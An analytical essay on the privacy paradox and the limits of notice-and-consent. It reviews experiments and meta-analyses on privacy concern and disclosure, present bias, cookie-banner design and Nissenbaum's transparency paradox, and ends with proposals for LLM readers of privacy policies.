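# The Privacy Paradox, the Transparency Paradox and the Limits of Notice

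## Do people act on the privacy concerns they express?

Notice and choice, which lawyers also call notice and consent, is a way of regulating the use of personal data. An organisation tells people which data it collects and what it does with them, and each person then accepts or refuses. Most people know it from website privacy policies and the box they tick before opening an account. Legislators have also built on it. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, gives people the right to find out what data a company has collected about them and to opt out of the sale of those data. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2021) calls the chores that follow, such as reading policies and changing settings, "privacy self-management".

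Notice and consent is appealing partly because privacy is commonly defined as control over information. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) treats informational privacy as control over whether and how others gather, store, process and pass on personal data. On that definition, people who learn of a practice and agree to it keep their privacy, because they have exercised control. The other reason is an analogy with shopping, where buyers who can read the label choose the product that suits them and firms that sell bad products lose customers. *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) found this reasoning behind the American preference for self-regulation: if people care about privacy and trust published privacy statements, only companies with acceptable standards will survive.

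Privacy notices rely on people to read them, understand them, believe them, know what they want and act accordingly. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that a notice about complicated data practices can hardly ever be both complete and understandable. Alessandro Acquisti, Jens Grossklags and others have studied a different problem, whether people who want privacy act to protect it. People tell survey researchers that they value privacy highly, and then hand over their data for a small discount or for nothing. The privacy paradox is this apparent gap between the concern people state and what they disclose or fail to protect.

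The gap between people's stated concerns and their behaviour matters to policy because governments justify privacy rules by pointing to public concern. Some commentators reply that behaviour is the better guide. They argue that people give their data away for little in return, so they can't value privacy much, and legislators should hold back. Solove calls this the "behavior valuation argument". It holds only if the gap exists and means that people don't care about privacy.

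### Two early experiments

In December 2000 Spiekermann and colleagues brought volunteers, nearly all students, into a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. Buyers would spend their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60 percent discount. Participants first answered a questionnaire about privacy, then read and signed one of two privacy statements. The mild version listed their rights under EU data protection law and said the data would go to a reputable but unnamed European company. The harsh version warned that the data would go to an unknown entity for unknown uses.

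Inside the shop, an animated sales assistant called Luci first asked them for their home address without giving a reason, though they could click a button to skip the field. Luci then asked up to 56 multiple-choice questions, each with a "no answer" option. Some were about the zoom or the jacket size. Others had little to do with the purchase, such as how photogenic or conceited the shoppers considered themselves.

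The researchers sorted the 171 people in the analysis into four groups by their questionnaire answers. They called the most worried group, about 30 percent of the sample, privacy fundamentalists. These people answered 86 percent of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points less than the least worried group, the "marginally concerned". About a quarter of the fundamentalists also entered their home address. Which privacy statement people were shown made no detectable difference to how much they told Luci. This is hard to reconcile with notice and choice, because a notice that promised almost nothing should have led some people to disclose less.

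Concern did make some difference, though. Across both versions of the statement, 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26 percent) gave their address, compared with 27 of the 42 marginally concerned participants (64 percent). The researchers were surprised by how much people disclosed despite their worries, but the 86 percent figure needs some care. The experimenters had told participants that the search engine would not work properly without truthful answers. Raters in an earlier test had also found only about a third of the camera questions relatively illegitimate, so the figure includes many harmless answers about lenses.

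Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, whose 2007 article established the term "privacy paradox", made a tighter comparison. As Kokolakis describes their design, they first asked students how willing they would be to disclose 17 specific pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for that information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. In a second study that repeated the procedure and looked at possible causes, perceived risk was related to what students said they would disclose, but the researchers found no support for the idea that trust in the recipient governed what they actually disclosed. Strictly speaking, this is a gap between intention and behaviour. The students mispredicted what they would disclose, but their privacy worries may have been mild or strong.

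### Do worried people share less?

Later studies mostly tested whether people who worry more about privacy share less, a question whose results are easier to compare across studies. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things have no linear relation. The correlation between concern and sharing would be negative if concern restrained people, and about zero if it made no difference to their behaviour.

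In the largest attempt to pool the evidence, *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried about privacy were about as likely as others to use social networks, which fits the paradox. But they used fewer online services, shared less information and took more protective measures. The correlation between concern and sharing was −.13 (95 percent confidence interval −.18 to −.07), based on 37 of the studies.

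Three years later, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, reporting that their analysis confirmed the paradox. They pooled correlations from earlier studies and fitted two path models, which are sets of linked equations in which one variable can affect another directly or through a third. One model included a direct effect of concern on disclosure, and the other left it out. They compared the models using RMSEA, an index of how poorly a model fits the data, on which lower is better. The model without the direct effect scored .008 and the model with it scored .368. They concluded that concern has no significant effect on disclosure.

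Dienlin and Sun's first objection, in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (2021), is that Yu and colleagues hypothesized "no effect" and then treated a non-significant result as proof of it. A result can be non-significant because there is no effect or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one.

The figures were also wrong. The formula for the index is

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

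where χ² measures the misfit, N is the sample size and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of pieces of information left over once the model has estimated all its arrows. With the extra arrow, the model of Yu and colleagues had nothing left over. Such a model reproduces the data perfectly, so its RMSEA is zero or undefined and cannot be .368. When Dienlin and Sun reran the analysis, they got 0 for that model and .08 for the other, ten times the published value.

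The original analysis also looked only at the direct effect of privacy concern on disclosure. Concern may also reduce disclosure indirectly, by reducing the intention to disclose. Dienlin and Sun argue that the analysis should use the overall effect, which the plain correlation captures. The correlation in the original paper's table is small, negative and, by the usual standard, significant (*r* = −.063, with an interval from −.120 to −.005).

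It is less clear how strongly this counts against the paradox. Dienlin and Sun suggest treating any correlation between −.05 and .05 as too small to matter. The 2017 interval lies entirely outside that range. The 2020 interval overlaps it, so on this test they suspend judgement about whether the 2020 data show a small negative effect or none. A second, Bayesian test favours a small negative correlation over zero by about four to one. They could not check the underlying estimates because the original paper did not report them. The 2020 analysis therefore fails to confirm the paradox, but the 2017 analysis provides stronger evidence against a zero correlation.

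None of these correlations is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. With a correlation of −.13, differences in concern account for about 1.7 percent of the differences in sharing. The figure is 0.5 or 3.2 percent at the ends of the 2017 interval, and 0.4 percent for −.063. If a population were split into a more worried and a less worried half, a correlation of −.13 with bell-shaped distributions would mean that about 46 in every 100 of the more worried shared more than the median person, compared with 54 in every 100 of the less worried. Concern does predict behaviour, but too weakly to be a good guide to what a particular person posts.

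A correlation this weak is easy to miss, which helps explain why early studies disagreed so much. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte calculate in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* that a study needs 762 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −.13. The median sample in the 2017 meta-analysis was 300. By the same calculation, a study of that size would miss the effect nearly four times in ten, and researchers who missed it might well report a paradox.

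In their own study, they interviewed 1,403 people, representative of the German population, three times, six months apart. People who worried more than others shared slightly less. Individuals also shared slightly less when they were more worried than usual, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between different people. But changes in concern did not predict changes in sharing six months later.

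*Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents, found that social media users who feel concerned about privacy, or who feel in control of it, are more inclined to take targeted steps to protect it. This doesn't support the earlier conclusion of the Benton Institute's *Why We’re So Hypocritical About Online Privacy*, a summary of the 2017 findings for general readers, that no amount of concern would make social media users more cautious. Use of the networks and disclosure on them were most closely associated with trust. A worried user may well stay on the network and tighten the settings, and a study that counts only membership or posts will classify that person as inconsistent.

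Much of this work is limited because the studies behind the pooled figures typically rely on self-reports of both concern and behaviour. People who like to think of themselves as careful may report both concern and careful behaviour, whatever they actually do. Spiekermann and colleagues logged what people did, and such observations remain the best evidence that people can disclose far more than their stated concerns would suggest.

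### Does disclosure show indifference?

Solove thinks the dispute starts from a mistake, because attitudes to privacy and behaviour are about different things and so don't conflict. An attitude is a general view of privacy's worth, while giving a birth date to a shop is a decision about the risk of sharing one piece of data with one recipient. A person can prize privacy and judge that particular risk to be small, just as a person can value their life and still cross a busy road. Sharing data with one company also doesn't give up privacy altogether, since many protections remain in place afterwards.

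Research on measurement gives the argument some support. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) points out that early studies often used a general question ("How concerned are you about your online privacy?") to predict a specific act, such as using one's real name. The paper's own survey asked 1,398 American adults separately about privacy from other users and privacy from institutions, and matched each concern to the corresponding protective steps. For both kinds of privacy, people who were more concerned reported taking more of those steps. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Herriger, Merlo and colleagues) reviewed 179 studies of newer technologies, including AI, and also concluded that the gap between concern and behavior is not inherently paradoxical when context is taken into account.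 Few of those studies had specified the context in any detail, however, so this conclusion is more a proposed explanation than an established result.

The objection that general attitudes don't predict specific choices is weaker against the 2007 experiments, because those students had said which particular items they would disclose and then disclosed more. The situation had changed from a questionnaire to a person asking, but the students' misjudgment of what they would disclose still needs another explanation.

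In *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It*, a version of their article *Secrets and Likes*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2021) argue instead that people do try to protect their privacy but often fail. They cite a 2013 survey in which 86 percent of American adults said they had taken steps to remove or mask their traces online. By 2007, 72 percent of Americans had signed up for the national Do Not Call Registry, which bars telemarketing calls. Among Facebook users in the Carnegie Mellon University network, the share who showed their date of birth publicly fell from 86 percent in 2005 to 22 percent in 2009. Facebook then changed its interface, and information that many of these users had tried to hide became public again. In another survey, two-thirds of the people who had used private browsing overestimated how much it protected them. The three argue that commentators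 who declare privacy dead confuse what people want with what they can achieve.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring people's values from their choices. The method works when people understand the options and have a real alternative. Someone who joins a social network because all their friends are on it has shown that they value their friends' company more than staying off the network. Their choice doesn't show how much they would value the same network without the tracking, because nobody offered it to them.

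The hardest case for this defence is an experiment in which the alternative did exist. Solove and Kokolakis both report that Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people in Germany buy DVDs from two almost identical online shops. One shop asked for the buyer's income and date of birth, the other for favourite colour and year of birth. When the shop that asked for income was one euro cheaper, nearly everyone chose it. Even when the prices were equal, about half the purchases were made there. Yet 95 percent of people said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

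These buyers clearly put little value on keeping those facts from that shop at that moment. But this would show indifference to privacy only if they noticed the difference between the forms and had some idea of what might follow from it. Noticing seems to matter. In a shopping experiment that Kokolakis describes, buyers favoured the more protective shops when a search engine displayed each shop's privacy practices compactly beside the results. Foreseeing the consequences is harder, and *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) attributes the seemingly inconsistent behaviour to uncertainty about risk.

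## Why do people who value privacy give it away?

*Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) gives an older and broader explanation that includes uncertainty about risk. It describes three obstacles that people who want privacy face in protecting it: incomplete information, bounded rationality and systematic departures from rational choice.

People have incomplete information when they don't know facts that bear on a decision, such as who will receive their data and what harm may follow. A customer usually doesn't know what a shop plans to do with their address. Companies also pass data to each other in deals the customer has no part in. No one knows some of the facts, such as the chance that a detail released today will help an identity thief in five years.

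Even if a notice supplied every fact, readers would still have to work out what the facts meant for them. People can take in and reason through only so much information, a limit Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, so they rely on simplified models and rules of thumb. Acquisti and Grossklags don't consider this foolish, since a rule of thumb often works well enough.

Even someone who had all the facts and could work out the best course of action might not follow it. People mispredict what they will want later, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and choose immediate pleasures even when the later harm is greater. Each obstacle would therefore remain if the ones before it disappeared, and a perfect notice would remove only the first, incomplete information.

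In May 2004 the two researchers paid 119 people $16 each to complete an anonymous online survey, which they presented as a survey about e-commerce to avoid attracting people with strong views on privacy. All the respondents were or had been in higher education, and 89.2 percent were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Yet of those highly concerned about giving out offline identifying data, such as their name and address, 87.5 percent had joined a supermarket loyalty scheme using their real details.

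Some respondents lacked information. Acquisti and Grossklags asked them to estimate the chance that a stranger could identify someone from only their date of birth, sex and zip code, and 68.6 percent put it at 50 percent or less. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had estimated that these three facts single out 87 percent of Americans. In answer to another question, 34.5 percent said that nobody besides the buyer and the merchant has data about an online card purchase. They must have known that a bank handles card payments, but it didn't come to mind, so Acquisti and Grossklags treat the answer as a sign of bounded rationality. On a test unrelated to privacy, 44.0 percent discounted time inconsistently, meaning they did not mark down delayed rewards at a constant rate.

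The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the loyalty-card figure comes from fewer than 50 people. The test of time preferences is not direct evidence about privacy. Acquisti and Grossklags call their evidence on psychological departures preliminary and write that the gaps they found "do not imply irrationality or reckless behavior". A shopper who worried about privacy may have decided that the discounts were worth the loss of it.

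### Putting protection off

The departure from rational choice that Acquisti has examined most closely is present bias. This is giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so that a plan to act later is dropped when the time comes. Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, applied a standard economic model of it to privacy. In the model, the value a person puts today on a series of gains and losses is

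U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the gain or loss now, u₁ the one in the next period, and so on. The discount factor δ captures ordinary impatience and shrinks a payoff by the same proportion for each period of delay. Present bias enters through β, which shrinks everything that does not happen now. A person with β = 1 has no present bias.

Suppose a privacy tool takes 10 units of effort to set up and prevents 15 units of harm one period later, and a person has β = 0.6 and δ = 1. If she plans to set it up tomorrow, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so β reduces both, and the plan is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3. She sincerely intends to do it. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts in full and β reduces only the benefit. Setting up the tool is now worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she puts it off.

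She has learned nothing new in the meantime, and her estimate of the harm is the same. With these values, she will plan to protect herself whenever the saving exceeds 10, but will do it only if the saving exceeds 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7. If the saving is between those two figures, she will keep planning to protect herself and keep postponing it. If she is asked about her plans in a survey, she will truthfully say that she wants protection, and her behaviour will seem to contradict her answer.

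The model also applies when the reward comes first. Acquisti imagines a loyalty card that gives a discount worth 2 on joining and then costs 1 in each of the next three periods, because the shop uses the data to charge the customer more. The customer loses 1 overall by joining, but to someone with β = 0.5 it looks like a gain of 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

Delay is most harmful when the risk is growing. In another of Acquisti's invented examples, protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third, while the expected loss from going without it for another period rises from 7 to 9 to 15. Someone without present bias pays 5 at once. Someone with β = 0.5 halves the expected loss when deciding whether to wait. Economists call people with this bias "naive" if they don't foresee it in themselves. Naive people compare 5 with 3.5, then 6 with 4.5, then 8 with 7.5, and wait each time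 until they face the loss of 15. "Sophisticated" people have the same bias but know it. They also wait at first, but pay 6 in the second period because they foresee that they would delay again in the third.

This is why Acquisti concluded that more information and awareness would not be enough to protect privacy. But the model shows only that present bias could produce the behaviour. The 2004 survey provides slight evidence that it does. In the survey, 54.2 percent of respondents had joined a do-not-call list, which stops an immediate nuisance, while 82.3 percent had never put a fraud alert on their credit report, which guards against a distant and larger harm. However, about a third of those who had never used an alert did not know that they could, so incomplete information is enough to explain their inaction.

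### What privacy is worth depends on the starting point

Economists who infer the value of privacy from behaviour assume that people have a fairly stable price for it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested this assumption in *What is privacy worth?* by giving 349 women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall gift cards for answering a short survey. Apart from a control group, everyone ended up with either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card that let the researchers link her name to her purchases.

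Among shoppers who received an anonymous $10 card and could swap it for a $12 card that was not anonymous, 52.1 percent kept the anonymous card. Among those who started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, only 9.7 percent did. Both groups had the same final choice, so these shares would have been about the same if people had a fixed price for keeping their purchases private. In the control group, the anonymous card was also worth more, and 95.7 percent took it, so the shoppers had evidently understood the offer.

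Two other groups chose between the cards without being given one first. In these groups, 42.2 percent chose the anonymous card when the description listed it first, and 26.7 percent chose it when it was listed second. This is weaker evidence, because the difference was borderline statistically significant and the researchers ran the two versions on different weekends.

The usual explanation for the main result is that people feel losing something more keenly than gaining it. Inertia may also have played a part, since keeping a card is easier than swapping it. Either way, the result undermines attempts to infer the value of privacy from market behavior. Most internet users are in the position of the shoppers who started with the $12 card, because companies collect their data unless they spend time or money to prevent it. Their reluctance to pay doesn't show how much they would demand to give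 up privacy if they already had it.

People who are unsure how much to worry also take cues from their surroundings, which can be misleading. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein) describes an online experiment in which people were more willing to reveal incriminating things on a casual-looking website headed "How Bad R U" than on a formal one, although other people had judged the formal site much safer.

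Feeling in control can also lead people to disclose more. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, asked students to fill in profiles for a new campus website. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and another that it would publish a random half. The second group ran half the risk of exposure but had less say over whether their answers would appear. They answered 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first group. The drop was greatest for intrusive questions, which wouldn't be easily explained by students seeing less point in filling in a profile that might not be published. The researchers think that people concentrate on the decision to release information and forget how little control they have over what others do with it. Notice and choice gives people this control over release.

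### The effect of one more click

Companies can use these tendencies through choice architecture, which is how options are laid out, including the defaults and the number of clicks each option takes. The most familiar example is the cookie banner. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 American internet users install a browser extension that showed them one of six banners, chosen at random, when they first visited a site. The extension passed their choices on to the site wherever it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

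When a neutral cookie banner displayed every option, people accepted all cookies 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent in ordinary browsing. When the banner hid "reject" behind a settings button, the rejection rate fell by 17.8 percentage points from 24 percent on the assigned sites, and by 9.4 points from 14 percent in ordinary browsing. Changing the colours or the order of the buttons had much smaller effects.

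Going through the settings took people about four seconds longer. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, which the researchers use to value time, four seconds are worth about four cents. An economist who trusts revealed preference would conclude that most people who reject cookies value doing so at less than four cents. Present bias could also explain the result, because clicking takes effort now and any harm from tracking comes later. Some people may also not have realised that they could refuse through the settings button. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a website can prevent most refusals without changing its privacy policy.

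Many participants also misunderstood the banner. In ordinary browsing, 22 percent of responses to the neutral design were to close it without choosing. When asked afterwards what closing the banner does, 52.2 percent of participants wrongly believed that it refuses cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

Farronato and colleagues then built a model of users' preferences to estimate what different rules would be worth to them. Choosing once in the browser was worth $3.70 more per user a week than the best possible banner. Most of the gain is time saved, because people spent about seven seconds on each banner and visited 53 different sites a week. Ensuring that everyone understood what closing the banner does would add only about $0.20.

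These sums are a poor measure of the harm that tracking may do. The model corrects for the mistake about closing the banner and for the effects of the banner's design, but otherwise it treats people's choices as a fair guide to what is good for them. If users accept cookies because they can't foresee the consequences, the model counts their acceptance as a benefit. The participants had also agreed to let researchers record their browsing, so they probably included few very private people.

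### Temptation or uncertainty?

Present bias and incomplete information can produce the same behaviour, but they call for different remedies. If people disclose because they give in to temptation, the law can help with protective defaults, cooling-off periods and ways to commit in advance. People who disclose because they can't judge the risk need better information and the chance to change their minds later. Cofone argues that incomplete information is the better explanation and warns that defaults and nudges may be misdirected.

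Present bias can explain why someone prefers $100 today to $150 in a year, yet prefers $150 in fifteen months to $100 in three months. Doubt about whether the payer will go bankrupt can explain it too. A payer that survives the first three months is probably sound, so waiting another year after that looks less risky than waiting a year from today. A rational person could therefore make both choices, and some of the 44.0 percent who discounted inconsistently in the 2004 survey may have had no bias.

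Cofone distinguished the two explanations by looking at what people would pay for. People who know they are easily tempted should pay to limit their own future choices, like a gambler who leaves the credit cards at home, while people who know they lack information should pay to keep their options open until they learn more.

The experiment offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher for completing a survey. They could have $7 if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or $5 if they did not. They could choose at once or wait about a week for an email with more details about the website. Waiting lowered both vouchers by $1 for one group, choosing at once lowered them by $1 for another, and the control group faced neither penalty.

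| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Deciding later costs $1 (118) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding early costs $1 (120) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone counts the 14.4 percent who gave up a dollar to decide later as paying for flexibility, and the 10.0 percent who gave up a dollar to lock in privacy as paying for commitment. The penalty on waiting reduced the share who waited by 34 percent, which was not statistically significant, while the penalty on deciding early reduced the share who locked in privacy by 60 percent, which was statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is the main reason they discount future privacy.

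The data are too weak to support so firm a conclusion. The gap between 14.4 and 10.0 percent is 17 people against 12, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. It is also unclear whether the two reductions differ. The article's confidence interval for the 34 percent fall runs from a 62 percent fall to a 15 percent rise, which includes the 60 percent fall that Cofone contrasts it with.

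Cofone also gives weight to the 60.8 percent who waited when deciding early cost a dollar. But people in that group got a dollar more for waiting, so anyone who wanted the dollar would have waited, whether or not they cared about the extra information. When waiting was free and paid nothing extra, only 21.8 percent chose it. The comparison is also lopsided because it counts everyone who paid to wait, whichever voucher they later chose, but leaves out the 29.2 percent who gave up a dollar to choose disclosure at once. Those people were not committing themselves to privacy, but they clearly did not value flexibility at a dollar.

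The design gave participants little chance to be tempted. Everyone received their voucher at the same time, about two weeks after the survey, so even those who decided at once couldn't trade privacy for an immediate reward. As Cofone acknowledges, only people who understand their own weakness will pay for commitment. Naive people, who in Acquisti's model never get round to protecting themselves, would pay for neither option, so a low demand for commitment can't rule out present bias.

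The shopping experiment with privacy practices in the search results gives Cofone's view better support. Acquisti and colleagues report in their review that most buyers paid about 5 percent more to use a more protective shop, so at least some people will act on privacy information that they can see and compare. Temptation may still matter elsewhere, and Cofone accepts that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data in ways they can't foresee.

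A protective default could help in both cases because it doesn't require willpower or an estimate of the risk, but it also burdens people who want to share their data. In the cookie study, the banner that served users best displayed every option and treated closing it as acceptance, because most people accepted cookies when they had a free choice. Whether that is the right default depends on how well they understood what they were accepting.

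## Can a notice be both complete and understandable?

Even a fair banner, with "reject" beside "accept", gives people little idea of what they are accepting. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that no notice can solve this problem when data practices are complicated. People will not understand a notice detailed enough to describe the practices, and one short enough to understand omits details that matter. She calls this the transparency paradox.

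Nissenbaum argues that to make a real choice about dealing with a company, people need a notice that contains the relevant facts, and they need to understand it. If the notice describes every flow of data, with every condition and exception, hardly anyone will read it and few of those who do will follow it, which is another example of bounded rationality. A summary in the style of a nutrition label is quick to read, but it leaves out who the company's partners are, what they receive, what they have promised and how they will use the data. Nissenbaum thinks these are the details likely to make a difference. She concludes that companies can almost never write a notice that is both clear and complete, as consent requires.

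Nissenbaum's example is behavioural advertising, in which companies track what people do online to choose which adverts to show them. A website could say "we share data with partners", which everyone would understand but which would tell them almost nothing. A complete notice would list every recipient and every use. Nissenbaum cites an April 2011 list of 2,766 advertising servers and a small cooking blog with 17 trackers. The complete notice would also soon be out of date, because new firms keep entering the business and signing new contracts with each other. She suspects that only a handful of experts could work out everything that happens to the data, and that most owners of websites carrying these adverts could not. An owner who doesn't know where the data go can't write a complete notice, however long, so part of the problem would remain even if every visitor were a patient and expert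 reader.

The step about summaries is easier to dispute. Nissenbaum gives little evidence that the missing details would change people's choices, and for many people they might not. Someone who objects to all sharing needs only the short sentence, and so does someone who doesn't care who gets the data. The list matters to people in between, who might let a weather service have their location but not an insurer. Nobody knows how many people are in this group. Some of them may not act on such details, since the warning about an unknown recipient made no detectable difference in the Berlin shopping experiment.

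The argument also fails where the practice is simple. Nissenbaum allows for "rare instances" and gives the example, in an endnote, of a site that shares personal information with no one and destroys it after each session. One sentence describes that practice completely. Standard terms could make short, complete notices possible for more complicated practices. If the law specified what an "advertising partner" may receive and do, a notice would only need to use that term, because people could learn its meaning once and rely on it everywhere. But such a notice would be short only because the law had already restricted what companies may do, which is close to the remedy Nissenbaum proposes.

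### Rules behind the consent form

An obvious objection to Nissenbaum is that informed consent seems to work in medicine, even though most patients are bad at judging probabilities and can't picture their own organs. Nissenbaum answers that patients agree to surgery because they trust the surgeon's long training, the licensing boards, the oversight by other doctors, the professional codes and the health system's general aim of keeping them well, rather than because of the form they sign. These safeguards took centuries to develop and sometimes fail, but they rule out many of the worst options before the patient chooses. Someone who clicks "accept" on a website has few comparable assurances, so their protection depends almost entirely on what they agree to.

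Nissenbaum doesn't want to abolish notice and consent. She writes that it may be the best approach while supporting assurances develop, which could take decades. Even after that, she would keep consent for matters on which people's preferences differ.

She bases the content of those assurances on contextual integrity, her theory that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the social setting it came from. Each norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. Patients accept that their doctor may show their records to a specialist, but they would be shocked if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company, because the recipient and the conditions would be different.

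Most online activities have an offline counterpart whose norms can carry over. A bank should protect records of what customers do on its website by the same standards as their other financial information. Search engines are newer, but people use them much as they use libraries, to look things up freely. Nissenbaum infers that search companies should keep search histories strictly confidential and perhaps delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with their records. Where an activity has no close counterpart, she starts from its purpose. A politician's website that invites citizens to respond should encourage frank discussion, and people will be less frank if they expect the campaign to trade their views for money or favours.

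Such rules would bind a company whether or not anyone read its notice. They would also reduce what the company has to explain in the notice.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis objects that privacy rules based on contextual integrity would favour companies in court. A judge would have to decide which older setting a new service resembles, what the norms of that setting are, and whether a departure from them does enough good to justify it. Lawyers can argue about each of these questions, so a company that fights such cases regularly and can pay for the best lawyers will tend to win against an individual who goes to court once. In Diamantis's invented example, Google defends sharing people's search histories by arguing that it helps their research by connecting them with relevant experts. Diamantis expects the range of protected information to shrink over many cases.

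This is a serious problem for contextual integrity as a general standard that judges apply case by case. It is less serious if legislators use the theory to write specific rules, such as a ban on passing on search histories, because judges then have fewer questions to settle. But companies can lobby legislators too. Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory would do better, and is critical of notice and choice, under which companies could do almost anything they disclosed.

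### Shorter notices

Legislators have mostly kept notices and tried to improve them. The usual complaint is that they take too long to read. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long it would take an American internet user to read the policy of every site they visited, once a year. The median policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. The total came to 244 hours, with a range from 181 to 304, or about 40 minutes a day at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. (Later writers often quote 201 hours, a figure that appears in the paper's conclusion but doesn't match its own table.)

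McDonald and Cranor valued this time at $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion a year. The number of sites is the least certain part of their estimate. They had only weekly and monthly counts, so they extrapolated the overlap between weeks to a whole year. They thought the result might be too low, but people probably return to more of the same sites over a year than over a month, which would make it too high. Even with half as many sites, reading the policies would take a person about 120 hours a year. Some policies have also grown longer. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* reports an average of about 3,346 words across 11 providers of large language models.

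A one-minute summary on every site would cut the 244 hours to about 24. But shortening policies may save less effort than this suggests. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to answer five questions using one of six policies, which ranged from 928 to 6,329 words. The median times varied only from 18 to 26 minutes, so people needed a long time to find answers even in short policies.

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether simpler notices inform people better or make them more careful. They randomly varied the format of the privacy notice in a survey about sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people would want to know who will see their answers. The formats used techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, and a warning box highlighting the least expected terms. Simplification had little or no effect on what respondents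 understood or revealed. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the two circulated a draft before collecting the data because they feared that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations.

Nissenbaum argues that a summary leaves out what matters, and Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment found that people may not take in even what it contains. But *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's literature review for the British government, found that summary tables, shorter texts, icons and explanations at the right moment could all help people understand terms and privacy policies. The setting probably matters too. People answering a survey see only one notice, while the online shoppers who paid more for privacy could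 compare shops and choose another one.

European law requires privacy notices to be both brief and complete. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to inform people concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. Articles 13 and 14 list what companies must cover, including the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU, how long the company will keep the data, people's rights, and the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities acknowledged this tension in guidelines revised in 2018 and recommended layered notices. The first layer gives the company's identity, its purposes, people's rights and whatever would affect or surprise them most, with links to the rest.

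Layering helps a reader who has a particular question and is willing to click. But most readers will stop at the first layer, a summary whose contents the company chose. Even the last layer may be incomplete in the way that troubled Nissenbaum, because the regulation lets a notice describe "categories of recipients" without naming the recipients.

A long notice can be useful even if customers ignore it. *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (2017) argues that shortening notices tailors them to consumers, the audience least likely to read them, at the expense of regulators, researchers and journalists, who are better placed to police companies. American experience gives this some support, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated published policies as promises and taken action against companies that broke them, which is easier when the promises are detailed. This is a good reason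 to require full notices, though they don't make customers any better informed when they click "accept".

### Longer notices, read by machine

People who will never read a long notice could have a machine read it for them. An earlier standard, P3P, relied on websites to code their policies in a fixed format that a browser could check for the user. Popular browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor note that most users remained unfamiliar with it. Large language models can work from ordinary prose instead. The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) proposed using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to make fine print short and simple. However, the resulting summaries, like any others, could leave things out.

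Przemysław Pałka and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers*. They want companies to write complete and unambiguous notices, however long, and people to ask their own questions of an LLM reader, a language model that reads the notice for them. This directly addresses the transparency paradox. A summary drops important details because somebody has to choose in advance what to tell everyone, whereas an LLM reader can answer one person's question about who receives their data and another's about how to delete an account.

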